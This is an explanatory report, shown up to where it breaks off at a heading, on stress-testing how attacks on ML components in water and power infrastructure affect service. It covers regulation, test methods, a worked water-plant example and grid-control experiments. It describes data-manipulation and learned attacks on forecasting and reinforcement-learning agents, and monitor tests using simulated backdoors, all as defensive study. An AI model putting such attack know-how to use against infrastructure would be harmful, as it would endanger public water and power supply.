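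Security researchers take attackers seriously but have spent much less effort on recovery. Segovia-Ferreira and colleagues cite large research efforts on detecting intrusions in cyber-physical systems but find little discussion of what to do after detection. Most responses are manual or fixed in advance. Yet the resilience score depends largely on the part of the performance curve after detection.

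ML researchers usually test a model by itself. They measure how often it errs under attack, which is easy to do and to compare across papers. Measuring how those errors affect a power grid would also require simulating the grid, its control software and its operators' procedures. According to Bulusu, most work on adversarial ML leaves out the effects of a wrong classification inside a feedback loop.

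Surveys show the same division. When Bagchi and colleagues compared their survey with earlier ones, they found that a review of resilience metrics by Cassottana and colleagues did not discuss data-driven learning or human factors. Surveys of attacks by Kim and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues focused on threats, detection and secure communication. Someone learning how to score resilience will therefore read a largely different literature from someone learning how attackers fool a model. Data from real incidents might have brought the fields together, but Bagchi and colleagues note that failure data are limited and that data on catastrophic failures barely exist.

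### Origin, layer and effect

Bulusu tries to give these fields a common vocabulary by classifying every disturbance in three ways.

- **Origin** is unintentional, adversarial or "control-semantic". The last term means that the software's picture of the machine no longer matches the machine, for example because a drone is carrying more weight than its controller assumes.
- **Layer** is the place where the disturbance first shows: the physical process, the sensors, the estimator, the controller, the firmware (the software built into a device) or the network.
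- **Effect** is a false value, a disruption of timing, or a mismatch between the model and the plant.

Three origins, six layers and three effects make 54 combinations. A sensor that reads too low because it is worn and one that reads too low because of an attacker share a layer and an effect, and differ only in origin. A threat-agnostic score ignores origin. This is harmless if both sensors produce the same performance curve, but not if the attacker times the false reading for the worst hour or repeats it after the repair.

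The classification is less helpful for tracing an attack through to the customer. "Effect" refers to signals and models rather than lost service. The classification also has no layer for human operators, outside data suppliers or ML components. Bulusu places ML components mainly between the sensors and the estimator, which suits a self-driving car's camera better than a demand forecast.

Bulusu then compares the research on different combinations, and judges that researchers have studied false values from attacked sensors most, attacks on timing less, and manipulation of the physical process least. These ratings are one author's judgement from a selection of representative systems and attacks, and the paper appears to cite the wrong work at least once. They are more useful for identifying neglected topics than for measuring the field.

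The survey ends with four gaps. One is manipulation of the physical process itself. Bulusu explains it with matrices, but a single number x, the deviation from the target, is enough to show the problem:

x_{k+1} = (a − g)x_k

The number a describes how the plant behaves when left alone, and g is the strength of the controller's correction. With a = 1 and g = 0.5, every deviation shrinks by half at each step. If an attacker changes the load on the plant so that a becomes 1.6 while g stays at 0.5, every deviation grows by 10% at each step. All the readings are genuine, so a check for false values would not detect the attack. Bulusu writes that few deployed systems monitor the plant's behaviour for such a change as a sign of an attack.

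Another gap concerns ML controllers. An engineer can calculate in advance whether a controller with a fixed gain g is stable. A neural network has no single gain, because its response to a small change in one input depends on the rest of its input. Bulusu finds little support for guarantees that cover the network, the plant and the uncertainty together. Without such a guarantee, nobody can convert a limit on how much an attacker can change the network's output into a limit on how far the plant will stray, so there is no general basis for assuming that larger ML errors mean greater loss of service.

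The survey also finds that some researchers prove a design is safe and others monitor the finished program, but few connect the two, so a proof may not hold for the device in the field. Finally, most systems lack the logs and synchronised records needed to reconstruct a failure, and operators' screens typically show raw values and alarms without explaining them. Without those records, an investigator would struggle to establish when an attack began, so any recovery time in the score would be partly a guess.

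### What the rules and guidance measure

Legislators and government agencies have also divided up the subject. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the robustness and cybersecurity of AI systems. Two EU directives from 2022 cover the operators. One deals with the resilience of critical entities, such as energy and water suppliers, and the other, NIS2, deals with the security of their networks and information systems. In the United States, NIST published engineering guidance on cyber resiliency, and CISA and its partners issued the guidance on AI in operational technology.

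| Document | What it calls for people to measure or report | Attacks on ML components | Loss of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, with the metrics stated in the instructions for use | Names poisoning and adversarial examples | No required measure |
| Critical entities directive | Users affected, duration and area of a significant disruption | No specific duty | Central |
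| NIS2 | Effectiveness of security measures, and significant incidents | No specific duty | Helps decide which incidents count as significant |
| NIST cyber-resiliency guidance | Metrics that engineers choose for their system | Not its main subject | Central |
| CISA's guidance on AI | Example targets for downtime, cost and equipment effectiveness | Lists them as a risk | Lists it as a possible impact |

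Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It covers errors and faults under robustness, where it also mentions backup plans, and deliberate manipulation under cybersecurity. Both sets of provisions apply to the AI system, and the duty falls on its provider, who often doesn't run the grid. A provider could show that a forecasting model resists tampering without knowing how many customers would lose power if tampering succeeded.

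Many infrastructure models may fall outside the article. The Act classes AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk when it serves as a safety component. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrows that term. Under its preamble, the system's intended purpose, as defined by the provider, must be to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation don't qualify. A demand forecast that a vendor sells as a way to schedule power stations efficiently could escape the high-risk rules. But an attacker's interest in the forecast depends on what happens when it is wrong, whatever its stated purpose.

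The critical entities directive comes closest to a performance curve because, when an incident significantly disrupts an essential service, the operator must report how many users it affected, for how long and over what area. The directive covers hostile acts as well as natural hazards but leaves cybersecurity to NIS2. NIS2 requires operators to manage risks to their networks and information systems, including by keeping backups and planning for crises, and to report incidents that cause or could cause severe disruption.

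With the doctored weather data, the provider might be responsible for the model's weakness under the AI Act, and the operator for the incident under NIS2. Neither law requires them to work out together how much service would be lost for a given amount of tampering.

Resilience frameworks usually leave attackers out, and NIST's cyber-resiliency guidance is the clearest exception. It assumes that a skilled attacker will get into the system and stay there, so it does not assume that recovery will be undisturbed. It aims to keep the organisation's essential functions going anyway. But NIST covers attacks on ML in detail in a separate publication, which classifies evasion, poisoning and other attacks. An engineer who wants to know how a poisoned model affects an essential function has to combine the two publications.

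CISA and its partners do cover both attacks and resilience in one document. They link manipulated models to lost availability and to compromises that spread between systems. They also link unexplainable models to longer recovery times. They tell operators to have failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. But they warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment by hand, which would make manual fallback slower or riskier.

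However, the guidance states these links only in words. It does give figures in a fictional example, where a company considers an AI system meant to detect generator failures 30 days ahead. The company's targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. All three concern ordinary operation, so a model could meet them for years and still fail badly if someone tampered with its data.

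### Which AI Act duties apply now

Article 15 does not yet bind providers of AI for critical infrastructure. The high-risk rules for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Other parts of the Act already apply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the bans on certain AI practices took effect in February 2025, and the rules on general-purpose models, governance and most penalties followed in August 2025. Most of the remaining rules took effect in August 2026. Infrastructure operators that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Omnibus weakened this duty, and operators now have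 to support the development of AI literacy.

Late technical standards are one reason for the postponement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the harmonised standards, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and were still working on the rest. Providers who follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, so the standards will strongly influence what an "appropriate" level of robustness means in practice. A standard that covers only the model's accuracy under attack would leave others to test how the attack affects the service.

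## What a stress test of a whole system requires

To find out how an attack on a model affects the service, engineers have to disturb the model and trace the effects through everything that depends on it. They do this with a stress test, which deliberately puts a system under severe conditions to find where it fails and how it recovers. Medicine and materials science used such tests first, and banks, nuclear regulators and infrastructure engineers adopted them later. *Putting EU resilience to the test*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, defines a cyber stress test as a targeted assessment of whether an organisation can withstand and recover from significant cyber incidents while still providing critical services.

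### How it differs from other tests

| Test | What the testers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Try to break into the system | Which ways in are open |
| Robustness benchmark | Give a model a fixed set of altered inputs | How often the model errs |
| Emergency exercise | Have staff respond to a scripted incident | Whether people know their roles and plans |
| Stress test | Disturb the system severely and let it respond | How much service it loses and how it recovers |

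The boundaries between penetration tests, robustness tests and stress tests aren't sharp. A basic penetration test can end once the testers control a pump. But under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which European financial authorities use, testers imitate real attackers against a firm's critical functions, including its people and processes. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) likewise defines robustness testing broadly enough to cover whole AI-enabled systems, though most benchmarks test only the model.

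An exercise can also serve as a stress test. *D5.2 Stress-test and evaluation framework* (Szokéné Peliká, Székely and colleagues, 2018), from the EU project SmartResilience, describes plans for nine case studies run as workshops, table-top simulations, games or drills. It sets a minimum acceptable level of service for each one beforehand, so the infrastructure can pass or fail. In a table-top test, however, an organiser decides how much service the plant loses. If the script has a water tank running dry at 14:00, the participants don't learn whether it really would.

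### Finding the weak part or watching the recovery

*Resilience stress testing for critical infrastructure* (Linkov, Trump and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes risk stress tests from resilience stress tests. In a risk stress test, engineers vary the load on a system to find the components that fail. A water utility might raise demand step by step until a pumping station can't keep up. In a resilience stress test, engineers examine how a disruption affects the system's ability to recover and adapt, taking into account its connections to other systems. The utility would then also want to know how long the town would be short of water, whether the power supply would allow the station to restart, and what the staff would change afterwards.

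Linkov and colleagues consider risk tests alone of limited use for interconnected infrastructure and propose combining both types of test in tiers. The idea builds on *Tiered Approach to Resilience Assessment* (Linkov, Fox-Lent and Read, 2018), which borrows a three-tier structure from regulators' risk assessments to match the complexity of the analysis to its users' needs. A utility could first screen its ML models on paper for those whose errors might affect supply, then simulate those, and run a full test with operators only for the few that still look dangerous.

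Few researchers have tested resilience against attackers. Cheshomi, Aydin and Comes (2026), in *A scoping review and stress testing framework for High Impact Low Probability events*, analysed 72 studies of infrastructure stress tests. Only four used human-made disruptions, including cyber-physical attacks, as their main stressor, and 66 examined a single sector. They also found that the studies paid too little attention to recovery and adaptation.

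### What existing methods ask for

The specification closest to the subject is *Stress-testing resilience of critical infrastructures exposed to cyber-physical threats* (DIN SPEC 91461, 2021), available free from DIN, the German standards institute. Operators compare a plant's performance curve with limits on how far it may fall, how long it may stay down, and how large the total loss may be. In one example, the curve drops to 25% of normal, returns to about 95% within hours and needs more than a month to reach almost 97%. That plant would fail a strict limit on how far performance may fall but could pass a generous limit on how long it may stay down.

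DIN explicitly covers cyberattacks but has no section on ML. An operator could add a manipulated model as another scenario, but would have to work out how to build that scenario. The curve may also be misleading, because the "functionality level" can combine supply with indicators of preparedness and protection. Good emergency plans might then offset part of a water shortage in the measured level.

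Jovanović (2025), in *Stress-Testing the Resilience of Critical Infrastructures Exposed to Polycrises*, extends this method to extreme threats and to several crises at once. Analysts use indicators for both the threat and the infrastructure in five phases: risk analysis, preparation, absorption, recovery and adaptation. Recording the threat improves on a threat-agnostic score because each result then comes with a description of what caused it. However, Jovanović treats AI as a tool for analysing resilience, not as a target. As with the cyber-resilience matrix, experts can also rate the indicators without running the system, so the indicators don't show how a plant's controller would respond to a bad forecast.

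FAIREST, a US defence-funded framework led by researchers at Virginia Tech, begins with the AI. SERC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2025) sets out nine elements for planning tests, divided into phases for planning, response and human-AI teaming. SERC's *Research Highlight* (2026) lists requirements to test, including whether the system detects its own degradation, whether anyone can find the cause, whether operators are ready to step in, and whether the system passes a retest.

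The researchers demonstrated FAIREST in a simulation in which several agents cross a minefield as visibility worsens. The agents encountered fewer mines with the FAIREST strategy than with the degraded model. The researchers measured the mission's outcome and not just the model's accuracy, and a test of a power grid would have to do the same. But poor visibility, unlike an attacker, isn't deliberately timed and doesn't adapt to countermeasures. FAIREST classifies adversarial disturbances, but SERC leaves modelling actual cyberattacks to future work.

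None of these methods traces the effects of a manipulated model through to the customer. An architectural stress test would follow a disturbance in an ML component through control, the physical process, operators and fallback to the service. The steps below build on the existing methods and add what they leave out, using a hypothetical water plant as an example.

### A water plant with a doctored forecast

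On hot days a town uses 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour between 06:00 and 22:00, and 400 an hour at night. The plant's two pumps together deliver at most 800 an hour, so a tank has to supply the other 200 an hour during the day, or 3,200 cubic metres in total. An ML model forecasts the next day's demand, and overnight the controller puts enough water in the tank to cover the expected gap plus a reserve of 800. Before a hot day, the controller fills the tank to its capacity of 4,000.

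An attacker alters the weather feed so that the next day looks mild and rainy. The model forecasts demand of 850 cubic metres an hour, which leaves a gap of only 50 an hour, or 800 over the day. The controller therefore stops filling the tank at 1,600 cubic metres. The day turns out hot, the tank runs dry at 14:00, and by 22:00 the town is short by 1,600 cubic metres.

The utility must first **name the service and the tolerable loss**. The service could be drinkable water at usable pressure. The utility might decide that supply may never fall below 75% of demand, that no shortage may last more than four hours, and that the total shortfall may not exceed 1,000 cubic metres. On the afternoon of the attack, the town still gets 80% of its water, which meets the first limit, but the shortage breaks the other two. Without limits fixed in advance, managers could call any result acceptable. The US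 Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on developmental testing, recommends involving testers early and making sure that requirements are testable, such as "no shortage longer than four hours" rather than "a resilient supply".

Next, engineers **map every decision that depends on the model**. The forecast sets the tank level, but the maintenance crew may also use it to pick a mild day for servicing a pump. If the crew takes one of the two pumps out of service from 08:00 to 14:00 on the day of the attack, the shortfall grows from 1,600 to 4,000 cubic metres. A test that included only the tank would miss more than half the shortfall.

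Organisations can easily overlook such links. Shelby (2026) writes in *The AI Resilience Gap* that, in financial firms, the teams that check models and the teams that keep services running rarely share a register, so a firm may examine a model thoroughly without linking it to the service it supports. The links also matter to the attacker. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) represents a cyber-physical system that uses ML as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and finds that the best manipulation of an ML component depends on those rules as well as on the system's current state.

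### Choosing the attack

The testers then **choose where disturbances enter the system**. In the water plant, an attacker could alter the weather feed, the meter readings used to retrain the model, the model's parameters, or the finished schedule on its way to the controller. The testers can use Bulusu's classification by layer as a checklist if they add outside data suppliers to it.

An attack's entry point determines what else it affects. Suppose the plant's fallback is a forecast based on last week's meter readings. An attack through the weather feed leaves the fallback intact, but an attack through the meters can corrupt both the model and the fallback. If testers attack only through the weather feed, they will conclude that switching off the model solves the problem.

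An attacker can also get into an office computer without reaching the pumps. *Closing the Applied Cybersecurity Gap in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a framework for water systems, treats the initial break-in, the route to the control equipment and the physical effect as separate outcomes. An attacker using the doctored weather feed could cause a physical effect without entering the control network, so a test that started with a break-in at the plant would not cover that attack.

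An **attack budget** limits what the attacker can change, reach or know. For the water plant, it might let someone who knows how the model works but can't read the maintenance schedule falsify temperature and rain forecasts for one night, within the range of the season. If attackers could change anything, they would defeat every plant, and the test wouldn't show the utility which defences are worth buying.

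The budget also has to take physical constraints into account. In a water plant, as in a power grid, false readings have to agree with one another to go unnoticed. If 800 cubic metres of water flow into a tank each hour and 1,000 flow out, the tank loses 200 an hour, so an attacker who wants its level to look steady has to forge the flow readings too. If the budget let testers forge only the level, and they assumed that nobody would notice, the test would exaggerate the danger.

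Random noise, the usual substitute for an attacker, instead understates the damage because its errors mostly cancel out. Independent errors of 150 cubic metres an hour would typically add up to 150 × √16 = 600 cubic metres over 16 hours, which the reserve of 800 would cover. The attacker's errors all go the same way and add up to 150 × 16 = 2,400. The plant would therefore usually pass a test with noise and fail one with the attack, although the hourly errors are the same size.

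### Running the system

A calculation on paper assumes that the plant behaves as designed. The next requirement is to **run the loop with the real controller or a faithful simulator**. The controller might contain an old rule that fills the tank to at least 2,000 cubic metres every night regardless of the forecast, so the town would lose 1,200 cubic metres instead of 1,600. Or a pump might shut down automatically when the pressure drops, and the town would lose more. Engineers would miss both effects if they tested only the forecast.

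Researchers already have facilities for such tests, including the physical testbeds SWaT (for water treatment) and WADI (for water distribution), which they have used to study attacks and anomaly detection. For power grids, *Integration and Validation of Multi-Layer Mitigation Strategies for Cyber Physical Systems Resilience* (Nandanoori, Westman and colleagues, 2025) runs control strategies on detailed grid models under natural events and cyber-physical attacks, and measures the system's resilience as well as the controllers' performance.

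The test should also **include monitors, operators and fallback systems**. Suppose the town has a standby well that can supply the missing 200 cubic metres an hour but takes two hours to start. The result then depends on when the operators realise the forecast is wrong.

| Operators notice | Well starts | Shortage lasts | Water not supplied | Score over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 12:00 | By 14:00 | 0 hours | 0 m³ | 1.000 |
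| At 15:00 | 17:00 | 3 hours | 600 m³ | 0.969 |
| Not that day | Never | 8 hours | 1,600 m³ | 0.917 |

The score compares the water supplied with the town's demand that day, which was 19,200 cubic metres. If the testers leave out the operators, they get only the last row and may buy a bigger tank when a better alarm would have been enough. They buy nothing if they assume perfect operators, because they then get the first row.

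The monitor needs testing too. Shelby warns that a degraded model keeps returning answers on time and in the right format, so a monitor that only checks whether the model is running will report no problem. In the water plant, a useful monitor would compare the forecast with the demand measured since 06:00, which is already 18% higher than predicted. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, recommends deliberately making a model fail through a simulated backdoor and checking whether the monitor detects the failure. Testers can't try every possible trigger, but they can learn whether anyone would notice a backdoor's effects without finding the real trigger.

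Then the testers **measure the service** itself. The forecast is equally wrong in all three rows of the table, so measuring only the model's accuracy wouldn't distinguish them. *Closing the Applied Cybersecurity Gap in Critical Infrastructure* describes the same problem in earlier research on water systems, which has mostly evaluated whether a method detects, classifies or locates an attack, and less often what the attack does to the water supply. The testers should also measure service locally, because when the plant delivers 80% of demand, the pressure drops, and houses on a hill may get no water while houses in the valley are barely affected.

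Finally, the utility has to **repeat the test after repairs**. At 22:00 on the day of the attack, supply and the performance curve are back to normal, but the tank is empty instead of holding its usual reserve of 800. If the crew shuts down the well, the pumps can raise the tank only to 3,200 by morning. That is just enough for another hot day, with no reserve, so a forecast error that would have been harmless the day before now causes a shortage. A National Academies presentation describes this pattern, in which a second event occurs before a system has recovered from the first.

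Repeating the stress test also checks the repair. If the utility adds a second weather service, the testers should let the attacker respond, for instance by attacking the meter readings instead. If they ran the test only once, they would credit the utility with a defence that works only against the original attack.

### Operators who rely on the model

The row of the table in which the plant ends up depends on people, and people who have worked with a good forecast for years may be slow to doubt it. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, offers a way to measure this. Liu divides people's performance after the AI gets worse by their performance before, and averages the shortfall:

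FR = 1 − average of max(0, 1 − q_k/q_0)

Here q_0 is the baseline, q_k is performance in period k after the change, and FR is "functional resilience". FR is the area score from performance curves, applied to a person's decisions instead of a plant's output.

Liu reanalysed five earlier experiments with 1,074 participants in total. The largest drop came in a chess experiment, where the reliability of the AI's advice fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth of thirty trials. Participants got 69.6% of their final decisions right before the change, 20.8% in the next five trials and 32.8% in the last five. The last two figures are 0.30 and 0.47 of the baseline, so FR is 0.385. The accuracy of participants' first judgements, made before they saw the advice, showed no comparable drop. Of the 48 participants with a high enough baseline for individual scores, about one in twelve got back to 90% of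 their earlier level.

Part of the drop comes from losing good advice, because the baseline includes trials with reliable advice. A utility would want to know whether its operators do worse with a doctored forecast than with no forecast, because switching the model off would help them only if they do.

Liu also compared people's answers before and after they saw wrong advice. Accuracy fell from 51% to 34% among non-experts judging art, and from 51% to 44% among people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology. The two groups did different tasks, so the smaller drop doesn't prove that expertise protects people.

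Distrusting all of the AI's advice is no solution. In the art experiment, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. A water operator who fills the tank to the top every night would defeat the attack, but would waste electricity on every mild day and get no benefit from the model. The test should therefore include ordinary days. Training may not be enough either. In another experiment, a tutorial made participants better at judging their own performance but barely changed how well they coped with misleading advice.

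Liu insists that a score means little without the challenge and the baseline that produced it. In the chess experiment, using all of the first twenty trials as the baseline, instead of only the last ten of those twenty, raises FR from 0.385 to 0.443 with no change in what anyone did afterwards. Liu wants each result to state the function under test, the baseline, the challenge, the period of observation, and measures of how people used the AI. For the water plant, reporting only "operator resilience 0.44" would omit these details. A complete result might be that crews started the well in time in nine of ten ordinary shortages and in four of ten with a forecast 15% too low, over one shift, and that most of the late crews had not looked at the tank level before noon.

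These were short experiments with individuals, and none took place in a control room. Operators have alarms, procedures and colleagues that could help them catch mistakes. But Liu points out that colleagues who look at the same forecast may make the same mistake. A second signature on the pump schedule is therefore a weak check if both people trust the same model.

### Objections to testing

The most obvious objection is that nobody can responsibly attack a working water plant. Banks allow controlled attacks on live systems under TIBER-EU, but a water plant cannot take back contaminated water the way a bank can reverse a false payment. Coppolino, D'Antonio and colleagues therefore extended TIBER-EU into a "hybrid" form of penetration testing that uses a simulation tool, designed for plants that handle dangerous substances.

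The German project CyberStress worked closer to a live system. According to TU Darmstadt's *Stress tests for more resilient power grids* (2026), the university and a grid operator installed a demonstrator in one of the operator's transformer stations, where an algorithm looks for anomalies such as the sudden jump in load that manipulated car chargers would cause. Engineers can use it to simulate attacks and try out defences under realistic conditions. However, the attack scenario targets the chargers, not the algorithm. A water utility could run a similar test without endangering supply by giving the doctored forecast to a copy of its controller connected to simulated pumps, while the real controller keeps the town supplied.

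The worry that simulators may mislead is harder to answer. Some simulators are now ML models trained to imitate slower physical simulations. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) tested such a model of heat and flow in a nuclear plant. Changing 3 of its 102 inputs within physically allowed limits caused an error of 34.2% in the predicted temperatures and moved the predicted hottest spot. The overall validation figures stayed within tolerance, which shows that a simulator can pass validation and still be wrong about the most dangerous spots.

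Engineers can reduce this risk by checking the simulator under the conditions that matter most. The water utility could let its tank run low on a mild night, with the standby well ready, and compare the real pumps with the simulated ones. Even then, a simulator is more reliable for comparing options than for absolute figures. If the simulated shortage is much smaller with a better alarm, that ranking may hold despite errors that would make a figure like "600 cubic metres" meaningless. It won't hold if the simulator leaves out something that only one of the options depends on, such as the electricity supply to the well.

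Cost is the most serious objection for small utilities, which may have no one who could build a simulator. *Stress testing power systems' systemic resilience against cyber-attacks* (Kuroptev, Grüger and colleagues, 2026), from the CyberStress project, suggests that regulators use stress tests to weigh the cost of defences against the estimated reduction in risk. The cost of a test can be weighed against its benefit in the same way. *Prioritizing simulation-based stress tests to assess the resilience of transport systems* (Nasrazadani, Nogal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for choosing which simulations are worth running without computing anything first.

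A tiered approach helps here as well. A spreadsheet is enough to show that a forecast 15% too low would require three times the water plant's reserve. A utility whose reserve covered the worst plausible error could stop there. One that found a gap could hold a tabletop exercise with its night shift to discuss when they would notice the error and what they would do. Only utilities that still saw a danger would need a simulator. Several could share one, although each would have to enter its own tanks, pumps and staffing.

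Regulators could spread the cost further. The CyberStress partners have recommended to Germany's grid regulator that stress tests become a legal requirement, and ENISA's *Handbook for Cyber Stress Tests* (2025) gives supervisors a step-by-step guide to national, regional and EU-wide tests. A compulsory test would also reach operators who would rather not learn about their weaknesses. But utilities that all face the same published scenario will prepare for that scenario, so the regulator would have to vary the attack each round.

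## Do resilience scores show the harm when a grid-control agent is attacked?

The first of the four assumptions is that a resilience score ranks disturbances by the harm they do. Engineers can check this by attacking an ML component in a simulator and comparing the score with the outcome. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) came close to this test in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*. They fed false data to a model that controls a simulated power grid, and measured its robustness and resilience. One attacker did far more damage than random faults by the robustness measures, but appeared milder than the faults by some of the resilience measures.

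They set out to supply the detailed method for assessing robustness that the EU's AI Act lacks.

### An agent that reroutes power

The model is a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It handles congestion management, which means relieving power lines that carry more than their limit. Suppose two routes connect a power station to a city, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, and one carries 110 while the other carries 50. An operator might shift 20 megawatts to the second route by changing how the lines connect inside a substation, leaving 90 on the first and 70 on the second. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) explains that even a small test grid allows many such changes.

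The grid, simulated in Grid2Op, has 14 buses, which are the points where lines, power stations and customers connect. Tjhay and colleagues ran 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps each. In the standard scenarios for this grid, each step represents five minutes, according to *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), so a full episode covers 28 days. An episode ends early if the grid collapses.

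*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of a 2026 competition that used the same simulator with a larger grid. A line disconnects if it stays overloaded for more than three steps, or immediately if it carries more than twice its limit. Its power then flows through the remaining lines, which may overload in turn, so losing a single line can start a collapse. Under these rules an agent has about a quarter of an hour to deal with an ordinary overload, so even a short period of false data can do damage if it comes at the wrong time.

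### Three sources of false data

Tjhay and colleagues changed only the agent's input data, not the grid itself. If the data show an overload on a line that is fine, the agent may reroute power unnecessarily and overload another line. If the data hide a real overload, the agent may do nothing until the line disconnects.

The false data came from three sources. The first was random faults, which imitate ordinary errors, and the researchers varied how often these occurred. The second was a gradient-based attacker, which calculates which small changes to the inputs would most mislead the agent. The third was an attacker that learns from experience when to attack. Timing matters because a false reading that is harmless at night, when the lines have spare capacity, may be disastrous on a busy afternoon.

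### Measuring robustness

The robustness measures compare a disturbed run with an undisturbed one. In simplified notation, G is the total reward, T is the number of steps the grid survives and N is the number of actions the agent takes. The subscript d marks the disturbed run and 0 the undisturbed one.

reward ratio = G_d / G_0

survival ratio = T_d / T_0

reward-per-action ratio = (G_d / N_d) / (G_0 / N_0)

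Each ratio is 1 if the disturbance makes no difference. Suppose the agent normally takes 100 actions over 8,000 steps and earns a reward of 8,000. Under attack, it earns only 2,000 before the grid collapses at step 2,000, so the first two ratios are both 0.25. If the agent took 25 actions before the collapse, it acted at its usual rate and the third ratio is still 1. If it took 100, the third ratio is also 0.25, because the attack made it act four times as often as usual.

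None of the ratios directly measures whether the agent's decision changed. ISO/IEC's international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) covers this with the term stability, the extent to which a neural network's output stays the same when its inputs change. Instability doesn't always cause harm, since false data can make a network choose a different but equally good way to reroute power. A network that is stable on almost every input can still cause a blackout with a single mistake.

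The standard requires a stability criterion to hold over a whole specified range of inputs, not just a set of examples. Thirty-five episodes could therefore show that an agent is unstable, but they couldn't prove that it is stable.

### Measuring resilience

The resilience measures describe how performance falls and recovers during a run. One is the lost area, the same idea as the area between normal service and the performance curve. Because some episodes end early, Tjhay and colleagues divide by the length of the run and report the loss per 1,000 steps:

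A = (1,000 / T_d) × Σ [F_0(t) − F_d(t)]

F_0(t) and F_d(t) are the undisturbed and disturbed performance at step t, and the sum covers the steps in which performance is degraded. A higher value of A means a greater loss, whereas the usual resilience score rises as performance improves.

They also count how many separate times performance degrades per 1,000 steps and measure how long recovery takes. One measure of recovery time is based on the state of the grid itself, so a grid that is still running but in an abnormal condition does not yet count as recovered.

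### Two rankings of the same attacks

| Measure | Learned attacker | Other disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, compared with normal | Below 30% | Mostly above 90% for random faults |
| Survival time, compared with normal | Below 30% | Mostly above 90% for random faults |
| Lost area per 1,000 steps | 109 | 146 for random faults at the 40% rate |
| Separate degradations per 1,000 steps | 0.38 | More than 0.38 |
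| Recovery time of the grid's state | 1,057 steps | 288 to 452 steps |

The first two rows clearly show that operators should worry most about the learned attacker. It also cut reward per action to less than 30% of normal. Early collapse alone can't explain this drop, because a shorter run normally has fewer actions as well as less reward. The agent must also have earned less per step, acted more often, or both.

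In the next two rows, however, the learned attacker looks less harmful. The lost area was about a quarter smaller under the learned attacker than under random faults at the 40% rate, and the learned attacker caused the fewest separate degradations. An engineer who saw only these two rows might spend the budget on better sensors to reduce random faults and leave the agent open to the attack that brings down the grid.

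Recovery time does distinguish the learned attacker from the other disturbances. At five minutes a step, the grid's state took about 88 hours to return to normal for the learned attacker, compared with 24 to 38 hours for the others. The resilience measures therefore disagree, and a composite index that averaged them could rate the learned attacker as more or less harmful than the other disturbances, depending on the weights.

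### Why an early collapse looks mild

The likely cause is that the averages cover only the time before the grid fails. This explanation is the report's own inference from how the measures work, and Tjhay and colleagues did not test it. Dividing by the number of steps survived makes runs of different lengths comparable only if the missing steps would have been like the others. A grid that collapsed on day eight is treated as if it had performed about as well for the remaining 20 days.

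The effect can be large, as this example shows. An agent is supposed to run a grid for 8,000 steps and normally performs at 1 unit per step. With random faults, performance drops by half for 280 steps in every 1,000, but the grid survives all 8,000 steps. With a learned attacker, the agent performs normally for 1,800 steps and at half its normal level for 200 more, and then the grid collapses.

The faults cause a loss of 0.5 × 280 = 140 units in every 1,000 steps, while the attack causes a loss of 0.5 × 200 = 100 units before the collapse, spread over 2,000 steps.

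| | Random faults | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Steps survived | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Separate degradations per 1,000 steps survived | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lost area per 1,000 steps survived | 140 | 50 |
| Average performance while the grid survives | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Lost area per 1,000 planned steps, with zero after collapse | 140 | 763 |
| Average performance over all planned steps | 0.86 | 0.24 |

When scores are averaged only over the steps the grid survives, the attack that destroys the grid looks less harmful on every measure. Averaging over the planned length of the run, with all the time after the collapse counted as zero service, corrects this. The grid then loses 6,100 of the 8,000 units of service under that attack, and the ranking is reversed.

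The published figures fit this explanation. Survival below 30% of normal means an average of fewer than about 2,420 steps. At 0.38 degradations per 1,000 steps, that is less than one separate degradation per episode, roughly as expected if performance typically declined once and then the grid collapsed.

The count may also be low because an attacker that chooses its moment strikes less often than random faults occur, which leaves fewer dips to count. Both causes may contribute, and separating them would require the number of strikes and the length of each run. The remedy works in either case, because it does not rate an attack as less harmful for needing only one strike to cause a collapse.

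Recovery time has a similar problem, because a grid that collapses never recovers during the run. If testers leave such runs out of the average, they discard the worst cases. If they count the time until the collapse as the recovery time, a quick collapse looks like a quick recovery. They should report the share of runs that never recovered alongside the average recovery time for the rest.

### How long a blackout should count

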